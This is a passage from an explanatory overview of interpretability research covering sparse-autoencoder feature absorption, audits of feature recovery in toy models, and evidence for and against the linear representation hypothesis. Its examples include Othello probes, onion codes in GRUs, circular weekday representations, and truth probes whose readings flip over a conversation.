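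With one latent each for the parent and the child, the word "red" activates both, for a penalty of 2. The SAE can instead point the child's latent along the sum of the two directions, so that this latent alone reconstructs "red" with a value of √2, or about 1.41. The parent's latent can be kept inactive on "red" by making its encoder row the parent direction minus the child direction. Reconstruction is still exact, and the penalty on "red" is 29% lower.

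The result, called *feature absorption*, is a latent that seems to detect colours but misses red. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* recounts that Chanin and other researchers found it in SAEs trained on language models, and that changing the SAE's size or sparsity did not remove it. In the worked example, it occurs without superposition, with only two perpendicular features in two dimensions. Students can try to reproduce it by changing the data function so that feature 2 is active only when feature 1 is. They should look for exceptions to a latent's apparent meaning, because a list of its strongest activations won't show them.

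### An audit with 32 features

The rest of *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, which an independent researcher published in July 2026, tests recovery in a larger toy model. The network has 32 features, eight hidden dimensions, a sparsity of 0.95 and an importance of 0.9^i for feature i. It stored the 22 most important features and dropped the other ten.

The audit trained SAEs with 128 latents on the hidden layer. Some used the sparsity penalty, and others were TopK SAEs, which instead keep only the k largest latents on each input. A stored feature counted as recovered if some decoder column had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it.

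| SAE | Active latents per input | Reconstruction error | Stored features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty, λ = 0.003 | 14.7 | 0.0031 | 15% |
| Penalty, λ = 0.1 | 4.4 | 0.0143 | 77% |
| TopK, k = 13 | 12.9 | 0.0003 | 11% |
| TopK, k = 4 | 4.0 | 0.0106 | 100% |

The SAE with the lowest error, k = 13, recovered the fewest features. It did no better than chance, since 128 random directions in eight dimensions would match about 11% of features at the 0.90 threshold. It could reconstruct the inputs without learning the right directions, because eight suitable latents can rebuild any point in eight dimensions. An average input activates only about one stored feature, so 13 active latents are far too many. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) argues more generally that SAEs learn the wrong features when the number of active latents is wrong.

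The audit also measured shrinkage by keeping each SAE's choice of active latents and adjusting only their values to fit the activations better. The values rose by 22.5% on average with λ = 0.1 and hardly changed with k = 4.

### A perfect match that never fires

A decoder column can point in the right direction even if its latent doesn't respond to the feature, so the audit tested each match in two ways. The ablation test activated one feature alone, set the matched latent to zero, and measured how far that feature's output fell compared with the average change in the other outputs. The steering test left the feature off, turned the latent on, and measured whether the feature's output rose.

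For the k = 4 SAE, ablation typically changed the target about 169 times as much as the other outputs. For the k = 13 SAE, the median effect was zero, because 17 of the 22 matched latents never fired when their feature was active. Those 17 are 77% of all 22 features, but the abstract describes them as up to 77% of the features that passed the recovery bar. Very few features passed, since this SAE recovers only about 11% of them.

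In a second training run, which gives a fairer count, two of 22 recovered features had a silent latent in the k = 4 SAE, and three of 18 did in the k = 13 SAE. The number of recovered features at k = 13 rose from about two to 18, which the audit attributes to training having converged to different weights. The k = 13 figures are therefore hard to rely on.

The cause of the silent latents is clearer. Features 1 and 8 formed an antipodal pair, and the same latent was the closest match for both by magnitude of similarity. Its similarity to feature 8 was −0.9997. Because the ReLU removes negative values, the latent fired whenever feature 1 was active but never for feature 8, so turning it off had no effect on feature 8. Pushing it in the negative direction raised feature 8's output and hardly affected the others. All five silent latents in the second run belonged to antipodal pairs.

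Students can avoid this mistake by keeping the sign of the cosine similarity, because a similarity of −0.9997 to a feature that is never negative isn't a recovery. They should also activate each feature alone and list the latents that fire, which takes one pass through the SAE.

The audit then tested an SAE trained on GPT-2, using 83 concepts defined by example prompts. Only seven passed a lower threshold of 0.5, and one of those had a silent latent. Seven concepts are too few to estimate how common the problem is in language models.

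### More features per dimension

The classroom exercise has 2.5 features per dimension. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations with 32 features per dimension. Each activation had 100 dimensions and was the sum of about 20 random feature directions from a list of 3,200. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, so both settings matched the data.

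When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. Three other current designs recovered almost none, even though they explained about two thirds of the variance in the activations. One of them, BatchTopK, matched only three of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three designs 7–9%, nearly all among the most common. All four explained about 71% of the variance, so you couldn't tell from the reconstruction score which had found more features. The data still consisted of sparse sums of fixed directions, as in the student's exercise, so success with five features in two dimensions is poor evidence that the same method works with thousands.

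### SAEs with random parts

For SAEs trained on language models, researchers have to use indirect tests. They check whether a short description predicts when a latent fires, whether a single latent can identify a concept, and whether changing latents edits one fact without affecting others.

Korznikov and colleagues asked how well an SAE could do on these tests without learning its directions freely. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. In one version, each decoder column had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The scores were close to those of ordinary SAEs:

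| Test | Ordinary SAE | Directions kept near random start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Descriptions predict firing | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| One latent identifies a concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results show that high scores don't establish that an SAE has found the model's features. But a column that stays "near random" can still learn a fair amount. A similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction lets it turn by 37 degrees, which is enough to give it a similarity of 0.6 with any chosen direction perpendicular to the starting one. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, chance alone would give a far lower similarity.

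Freezing the decoder completely is a stricter test, and it lowered some scores much more. The variance explained fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6, but the ability to identify a concept barely declined. This makes sense because the encoder decides when a latent fires, and these SAEs still had trained encoders. But even with a frozen random encoder, the identification score fell only from 0.70 to 0.65 in one comparison. An SAE with more than 70,000 latents will have some that track a given concept by chance.

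Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, explicitly not as a verdict on SAEs themselves. They suggest that any new design should have to clearly beat these baselines.

### Latents that change from one SAE to the next

A student who retrains the toy SAE from a new random start should find the same five arrows. SAEs trained on language models are less stable. Korznikov and colleagues cite work by Paulo and Belrose in which SAEs trained on the same data learned different features.

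The number of latents also matters. According to *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, latents in smaller SAEs seem to represent more abstract concepts, and latents in larger SAEs more specific ones. In the toy model, the student knows that five is the right number. In a language model, latents may keep splitting into more specific ones however large the SAE gets, in which case it is unclear which SAE, if any, recovers the model's own features.

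A common reply is that latents can be useful without being the model's own units. Shi and colleagues conclude that recovered features support useful detection and intervention in particular settings. In one test, GPT-2 had to work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. Researchers found that using recent SAEs to control the model's answer was competitive with using features defined by hand. The test did not depend on whether the latents were the true features.

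The reply is convincing for tasks where users can check the result. For example, a latent that fires on texts mentioning a deadline is enough to find those texts. The reply is less convincing when someone takes an inactive latent as proof that a concept is absent, since absorption and antipodal pairs both produce inactive latents for concepts that are present.

### Splitting the weights instead

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduces a method that splits a network's weights, rather than its activations as an SAE does, and tests it on the same toy model. The method writes W as a sum of rank-one matrices, which are matrices whose columns all lie along one line. Training pushes these matrices to add up to W, with as few of them as possible needed on any given input. To check which ones are needed, the method weakens the apparently unnecessary ones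 by random amounts and tests whether the output stays the same.

A correct decomposition of the toy model has one part per feature, containing that feature's column of W and zeros elsewhere. The method started with 20 parts for the 5-to-2 network. Five each learned one column, and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing. The average cosine similarity between the learned and true columns was 1.000, and the lengths were within 1% of the correct values. A network with 40 features in ten dimensions gave similar results.

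Extra parts caused no trouble because the parts must add up to the original weights. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this further by inserting an identity matrix into the hidden layer, which leaves the activations unchanged. In the 5-to-2 network, the method split that matrix into two parts, the smallest number of rank-one matrices that can add up to it. By contrast, a method that splits activations could keep adding more specialised latents to describe the same layer.

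However, recovery is easier here than for the SAE. The SAE is given only h, whereas this method is given W and the inputs x, in which every feature already has its own entry. A student could read the correct answer directly from the columns of W. The test shows that optimizing for the method's goals produces the right split when the features are laid out separately, which they are not in a language model.

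In the network with 50 neurons and 100 functions, the new method treats the weights leaving the neurons as a single block that the network uses on every input. An earlier method by some of the same researchers had split those weights into about 100 parts, roughly one per function. Bushnaq and colleagues think the single block is more accurate, but they hadn't known beforehand which answer was right. Even in a toy model, knowing every input feature doesn't always show how the network's weights divide into mechanisms.

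## Are features in language models fixed directions?

The toy model's encoder, h = x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + … + x_nW_n, makes three statements true by design:

- Contributions add up. Feature 1 adds the same vector whichever other features are active.
- Each feature has one direction, and its value only determines how far the activations move along it.
- The direction is the same on every input.

Any one of the three could fail in a language model while the others hold, and researchers have tested them with different experiments. Students who have spent a few hours plotting columns of W may expect all three to hold there as they do in the toy model.

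Elhage and colleagues note that the linear representation hypothesis only requires the step from features to activations to be linear, and that the features themselves are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input. Whether a representation counts as linear therefore depends on which properties researchers treat as features.

### A failed probe in Othello

In a study of Othello, a board game played with black and white discs, the answer depended on the choice of features. Martin Wattenberg, who also co-wrote the toy-model paper, and his colleagues trained a transformer only to predict the next move in games made up of random legal moves. A probe with one hidden layer could still read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. When the researchers changed the activations so that the probe read a different board, the network made moves that were legal on the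 new board. But a linear probe couldn't read the board, so the network seemed to be using information that it didn't store along directions.

Chris Olah suggested that the network might still be linear but with different features. Neel Nanda had the same idea independently and reports the outcome in a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues. The network plays both sides and represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, so a linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" works.

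The linear probe for colours failed because a disc's colour depends on the product of two variables. For one occupied square, let c be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The disc is black exactly when c × t = 1. Suppose the activations contain c and t along two perpendicular directions, and all four combinations are equally common. The product ct is then uncorrelated with both c and t, so the best linear prediction of the colour is its average. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product. Students can reproduce this in a few lines of code by fitting a linear regression to ct, which gives an R² of 0, and then to c, which gives an R² of 1.

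Nobody could refute the hypothesis if advocates could answer every failed probe by proposing other features. Olah's suggestion was better because it implied that someone could find features for which a linear probe would succeed, when the published evidence pointed the other way. Nanda also edited the board by moving the activations along the probe's directions, and the network then made moves that were legal on the edited board, as we would expect if each square adds its own contribution. These results come from one network trained on one game, and Nanda calls his evidence that the network uses these features circumstantial.

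### Packing two numbers into one

Elhage and colleagues also describe what a nonlinear code could look like. It stores two numbers x and y, each between 0 and 1, in a single number t:

t = (⌊Zx⌋ + y) / Z

where Z is a whole number and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With Z = 10, x = 0.73 and y = 0.4, this gives t = (7 + 0.4)/10 = 0.74. The first decimal place shows that x lies between 0.7 and 0.8, and the remaining digits give y exactly.

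If the decoder estimates x as the middle of its interval, the average squared error is 1/(12Z²) for x and zero for y. A linear code that keeps only one of the numbers, or only their average, has a total error of 1/12. The nonlinear code therefore has a ninth of the linear code's error at Z = 3, and it works even if neither x nor y is sparse. A network can't compute the sudden jumps of rounding down, but it can approximate them with steep straight segments. In tests by Elhage and colleagues, this approximate version still beat the linear codes when Z = 3 and the segments were 0.1 wide.

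The code is fragile, however. An error in t becomes Z times as large when the decoder computes y, and near a boundary even a small error can move y from one end of its range to the other. With Z = 10, a t of 0.699 gives y = 0.99, while 0.701 gives y = 0.01. Elhage and colleagues doubt that networks use such codes widely. They think such a code would seriously hinder interpretation only if a network did complicated calculations on the packed numbers without first unpacking them.

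The two contributions to t add together, since t = ⌊Zx⌋/Z + y/Z, but they lie along the same direction and can be told apart only by their size.

### Sequences stored by size

Some trained networks use a similar code. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) studied gated recurrent units (GRUs), which read one symbol at a time and keep everything they remember in one hidden vector. The networks had to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order. Networks with 48 to 1,024 hidden dimensions all learned to do this, and even the smallest repeated 95% of sequences perfectly.

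In the code that the smallest networks learned, a symbol has roughly the same direction wherever it appears in the sequence, and its size shows its position. Suppose symbol a is (1, 0), symbol b is (0, 1), and the three positions have scales 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence b, a, a becomes

(0, 1) + 0.1 × (1, 0) + 0.01 × (1, 0) = (0.11, 1).

The largest part of the vector is b, so the network outputs b. It then receives b as its next input, subtracts it, and is left with (0.11, 0), whose largest part is the a in the second position. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network removes one layer at a time. A linear readout along a's direction gives 0.11, which combines the contributions of a from two positions.

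To find out which code each network used, they edited the hidden vector to replace some of the symbols and checked whether the network repeated the edited sequence. They tried edits based on three possible codes: a separate subspace for each position, a separate subspace for each pair of neighbouring symbols, and the onion code. The table shows how often each edit worked.

| Hidden dimensions | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Onion |
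|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

Only the onion edit works in the two smallest networks. A control edit that couldn't learn how the scale changes with position succeeded 21% of the time. All three edits work in the largest networks, so the onion edit's success there doesn't show that those networks store symbols by size. Csordás and colleagues think the onion edit can imitate the way these networks close their gates one after another.

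Limited capacity only partly explains the onion code, because equally small networks that did not receive their own output as input learned linear subspaces. Feeding the output back in lets the network remove one layer and read the next. Probes designed to read the whole sequence at once, including a nonlinear one, failed on the onion code.

This result contradicts less of the toy model's formula than the paper's title suggests. The hidden vector is still approximately a sum of contributions. But length helps identify the feature here, which breaks the rule that a feature's direction identifies it and its length gives its strength. The toy model couldn't use this code because it has to read every feature in a single step.

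Nobody has shown that a language model uses an onion code. The code suits sequences that a network reads back in order, and Csordás and colleagues tested only GRUs. They argue that something similar might develop in language models, which also have to fit very many features into comparatively few dimensions. Their argument is a reason to look for an onion code in language models.

### Days of the week on a circle

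The clearest evidence against one direction per feature in language models comes from how they represent days, months and years. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) took sparse autoencoders trained on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, grouped latents with similar decoder columns, and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In both models, the days of the week and the months each formed a circle in the right order. The years of the twentieth century also formed one in GPT-2.

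Grouping the latents was necessary because the sparsity penalty hides shapes such as circles. Two latents could describe every point on a circle, but both would usually have to be active. An SAE can lower its penalty by learning many latents around the circle, with only one or a few active at a time. Someone reading the list of latents would then see them as separate features.

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave three models questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 questions about days correctly and 125 of 144 about months. Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143 correctly. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 and 10 correctly, so finding a circle doesn't show that a model can do the arithmetic.

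They then edited the activations at the word for the starting day, moving the point on the circle to another day and replacing everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all the prompts. In the early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer with activations from a prompt about the other day. When they also tried points inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the point's angle. So the models' answers depend on the plane, at least for this task.

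### Seven days as a sum of directions

A worked example shows how the days can be sums of directions without being seven independent features. Put Monday at 0 degrees on a circle of radius 1, and each later day another 51.4 degrees around. Let u and v be perpendicular directions of length 1 in the circle's plane. The activations for a day at angle θ are

h = cos θ · u + sin θ · v

so Monday is u, Tuesday is 0.62u + 0.78v and Wednesday is −0.22u + 0.97v. These are sums of two directions, but neither direction corresponds to a concept anyone would name. The value along u is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, and negative for the other four days.

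The same points can also be described as seven arrows, one per day, with exactly one active at a time. A ReLU output model can decode this representation without error. If each arrow has a squared length of 2.66 and each bias is −1.66, the output is 1 for the active day and 0 for the other six. Like the anticorrelated sets, the days can share two dimensions because they never occur together.

If the days of the week were independent features, each active with probability 1/7, 34% of inputs would contain no day and 26% would contain two or more. But when a word names a day, exactly one day is active. The order of the days also matters, whereas in the basic toy model, swapping the directions of two equally common and important features changes nothing. On the circle, a single rotation of 102.9 degrees turns every day into the day two later, and most other orderings of the days would not allow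 any rotation to do this.

Engels and colleagues call a feature with several dimensions *irreducible* if no choice of axes splits it into parts that vary independently or parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude could be parts that vary independently, and breeds of dog, each with its own direction, could be parts that are never active together. They measure how close a feature comes to having parts that are never active together by counting how many of its points can lie near one line. A line through the circle of days meets at most two of the seven points. If each day instead had its own perpendicular direction, Monday's coordinate would be zero on the other six days.

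These tests are purely statistical, and few of the high-scoring groups were easy to interpret. The groups for days, years and months ranked 9th, 15th and 28th among 1,000 in GPT-2. Engels and colleagues don't know whether the other groups contain features they failed to understand or multidimensional features are uncommon.

### A ring or seven spokes

Seven points on a circle don't show whether the positions between them also have meaning. Engels and colleagues found that phrases such as "very late on Monday" moved Mistral's activations towards the next day, which suggests that the circle represents time continuously. Researchers often describe such shapes as *manifolds*, smooth curves or surfaces on which every point stands for some value of a concept. Modell and colleagues formalised this idea in 2025, and other groups have reported similar shapes for numbers, colours and places.

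Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this suggestion and found little support for it. They fitted a smooth ring through the average activations for the seven days of the week in Llama 3.1 8B, then moved the activations around it in equal steps at an early layer. The model's output changed little near each day and quickly in between. Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL gave similar results. When they steered at a late layer, the output changed more smoothly, probably because little computation remained between the edit and the output.

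Time of day had its own direction. For prompts such as "It was 3 pm on Monday", 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the weekdays. Within that plane, changing the time moved the activations by at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases about the weather caused shifts of similar size. Neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving halfway to the next day along the ring changed the hour the model predicted for a train by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push along the time direction changed it by between one and two hours.

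Prompts that were uncertain between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", didn't fill the gaps either. The activations stayed at the angle of one of the days and moved towards the centre as the prompt became less certain. At an even split, they were 21–27% closer to the centre than when the prompt was certain.

These findings make the days look more like the toy model's features. Each day has a direction, and the vector's length depends on how clearly the prompt indicates the day. The days are still arranged in calendar order, but correlations in the data can produce that order, as the artificial months showed. Gupta and colleagues also cite Feucht and others, who found that a model can arrange a cyclic concept in a circle without using the circle for its calculations.

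But weekdays are an easy case for this conclusion, because there really are only seven of them. Gupta and colleagues left continuous concepts such as colour for later work. They also caution that the staircase depends partly on the model's scores for weekday names, and that researchers don't fully understand why activations have these flat regions.

### When a probe's reading flips during a conversation

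The toy model uses the same W for every input, so students never have to consider whether a direction keeps its meaning. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this question for factuality in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They gave Gemma 3, Google's open model with 27 billion parameters, yes/no questions followed by either the true or the false answer. A linear probe on the activations at the word "Yes" or "No" learned to tell true answers from false ones. They measured its performance by subtracting its score for the false answer to each question from its score for the true one, then adding up the differences. A negative total means that the probe scored false answers higher than true ones overall.

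Lampinen and colleagues first told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should answer everything with the reverse of the truth. After a few examples, the probe's total became negative even for basic science questions. This might only mean that the probe had learned which answer the model was supposed to give. They therefore trained a new probe on examples with and without the opposite-day instructions, to find a direction that indicated the truth in both.

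This more robust direction also flipped as the model processed a conversation in which a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. The probe's total for questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" became negative, while the total for general science questions stayed about the same. The same happened with a conversation about chakras in which the chatbot ends up calling itself a god. The accuracy of the model's own answers to questions related to the conversation also fell, from 86% to 36% for consciousness and from 78% to 0% for chakras, but remained at 95% for general facts.

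Lampinen and colleagues produced both conversations by replaying existing scripts as though Gemma had written them, but a real conversation with Gemma had a similar effect. When two chatbots in a script argued about whether they were conscious, the reading switched back and forth as the speaker changed. Science-fiction stories had much less effect. The change was somewhat weaker in a model with 12 billion parameters and small in one with 4 billion.

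One interpretation is that the direction for truth moved. Another is that the direction stayed where it was and always meant something like "true according to the role the model is playing". If so, the researchers gave the feature the wrong name, as the first Othello researchers did with black and white. The argument between two chatbots fits this second interpretation well, and Lampinen and colleagues favour a role-play explanation.

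Researchers could try to tell these apart by looking for a single direction that separates true from false answers to the same questions before, during and after many conversations, and then testing it on new conversations. If they found one, the old label was wrong. Repeated failures would make it more likely that no fixed direction for truth exists. Someone using the original probe as a lie detector would have the same problem either way.

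The study covers only a few conversations, most chosen to be dramatic. Because it reads the activations after the answer, it can't easily show whether the model uses this direction to choose what to say. In separate experiments, pushing the activations along a direction before the answer had opposite effects at different points in some conversations. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that methods such as SAEs shouldn't assume that a latent keeps its meaning throughout a text.

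### Context that only shifts the picture

Context doesn't always have such a drastic effect. Gupta and colleagues took tens of thousands of web excerpts ending in a weekday and read the activations at that last word. Activations for the same day were typically 0.65 ring radii from their average, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 apart. They then replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days and found that the preceding text had moved all seven days together, without rotating them much. After they subtracted this common shift, the scatter fell to 0.23, and the days formed seven clear clusters.

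The common shift therefore accounts for about 87% of the squared scatter. This is good evidence that the activations are roughly the sum of a contribution from the context and a contribution from the day. It also shows why reading a feature from one fixed plane can fail even when the feature hasn't moved, since the context's contribution interferes with a readout that uses only this plane.

Directions can also seem to change between layers, which the toy model can't show because it has only one hidden layer. Engels and colleagues fitted a probe for the circle of days at layer 8 of Mistral. Edits with this probe lowered the original answer's score relative to the new one by 2.58 at layer 8, but had almost no effect at layer 6. Edits with a probe restricted to the plane they had found with the SAE at layer 8 lowered this relative score by 2.01 at layer 8 and by 2.32 at layer 6. The plane was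 much the same in both layers, and the first probe had probably relied on details specific to layer 8, so a probe's failure to transfer doesn't prove that the feature moved.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) mentions work suggesting that representations in language models can span several layers. If a feature does, a direction at one layer would capture only part of it.

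### What counts as linear

After the first version of the paper by Engels and colleagues appeared, Olah replied that linearity is about addition and scaling. Features are linear if they combine by addition and if a feature's intensity corresponds to its length. Nothing in this requires a feature to have only one dimension. Engels and colleagues agree, and the title of their paper, which originally said that not all features are "linear", now says "one-dimensionally linear". They propose replacing the toy model's formula with

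h = V_1f_1 + V_2f_2 + …

where each f_i is a short list of numbers and each V_i is a matrix with one column per number. For the days, f_i is (cos θ, sin θ) and the columns of V_i are u and v. An ordinary feature is the special case with a single number and a single column.

The circle of days counts as linear by Olah's standard, but the onion code does not, because it still combines features by addition but uses a vector's length to encode position. Olah has written that if representations turned out not to be linear in this sense, it would be "back to the drawing board" for many questions, including how to interpret a network's weights.

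The practical evidence that features are linear is strong. Linear probes find a wide range of concepts in many models, and adding a direction to the activations often changes the model's behaviour in the expected way. Shi and colleagues rank such evidence by the strength of the claim it supports. A successful probe ranks near the bottom because it shows only that the information is present. Stronger claims require changing the feature and measuring the effect on the model's behaviour.

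Lewis Smith's 2024 critique separates a weak hypothesis, that some concepts are represented linearly, from a strong one, that all of them are. Successful probes support the weak hypothesis, but no number of them can establish the strong one, because researchers choose which concepts to look for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also cites Smith for a deeper objection, that some features may not exist as separate objects in the activations and may instead emerge from how a network's circuits operate. The toy model can't help settle this, because its features exist before training begins.

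Barez and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is "a useful approximation that holds in some settings", and the evidence so far seems to support them. The idea that features add together has held up best, and even the onion code relies on it. The idea that each feature has a single direction needs an exception for the days and months, though perhaps a smaller one than it seemed in 2024. The evidence that directions keep their meaning is the most mixed, so a student who plans to use a probe on long conversations should test it on them.

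Common methods also make exceptions hard to find. An SAE describes activations as a sum of directions however the network encodes information, and Csordás and colleagues warn that the field is settling on tools that can find only linear solutions. They found the onion code because their smallest networks repeated at least 95% of the sequences correctly, yet edits based on linear subspaces almost never worked. A similar sign in a language model would be a task that the model does well but that edits along directions consistently fail to change.
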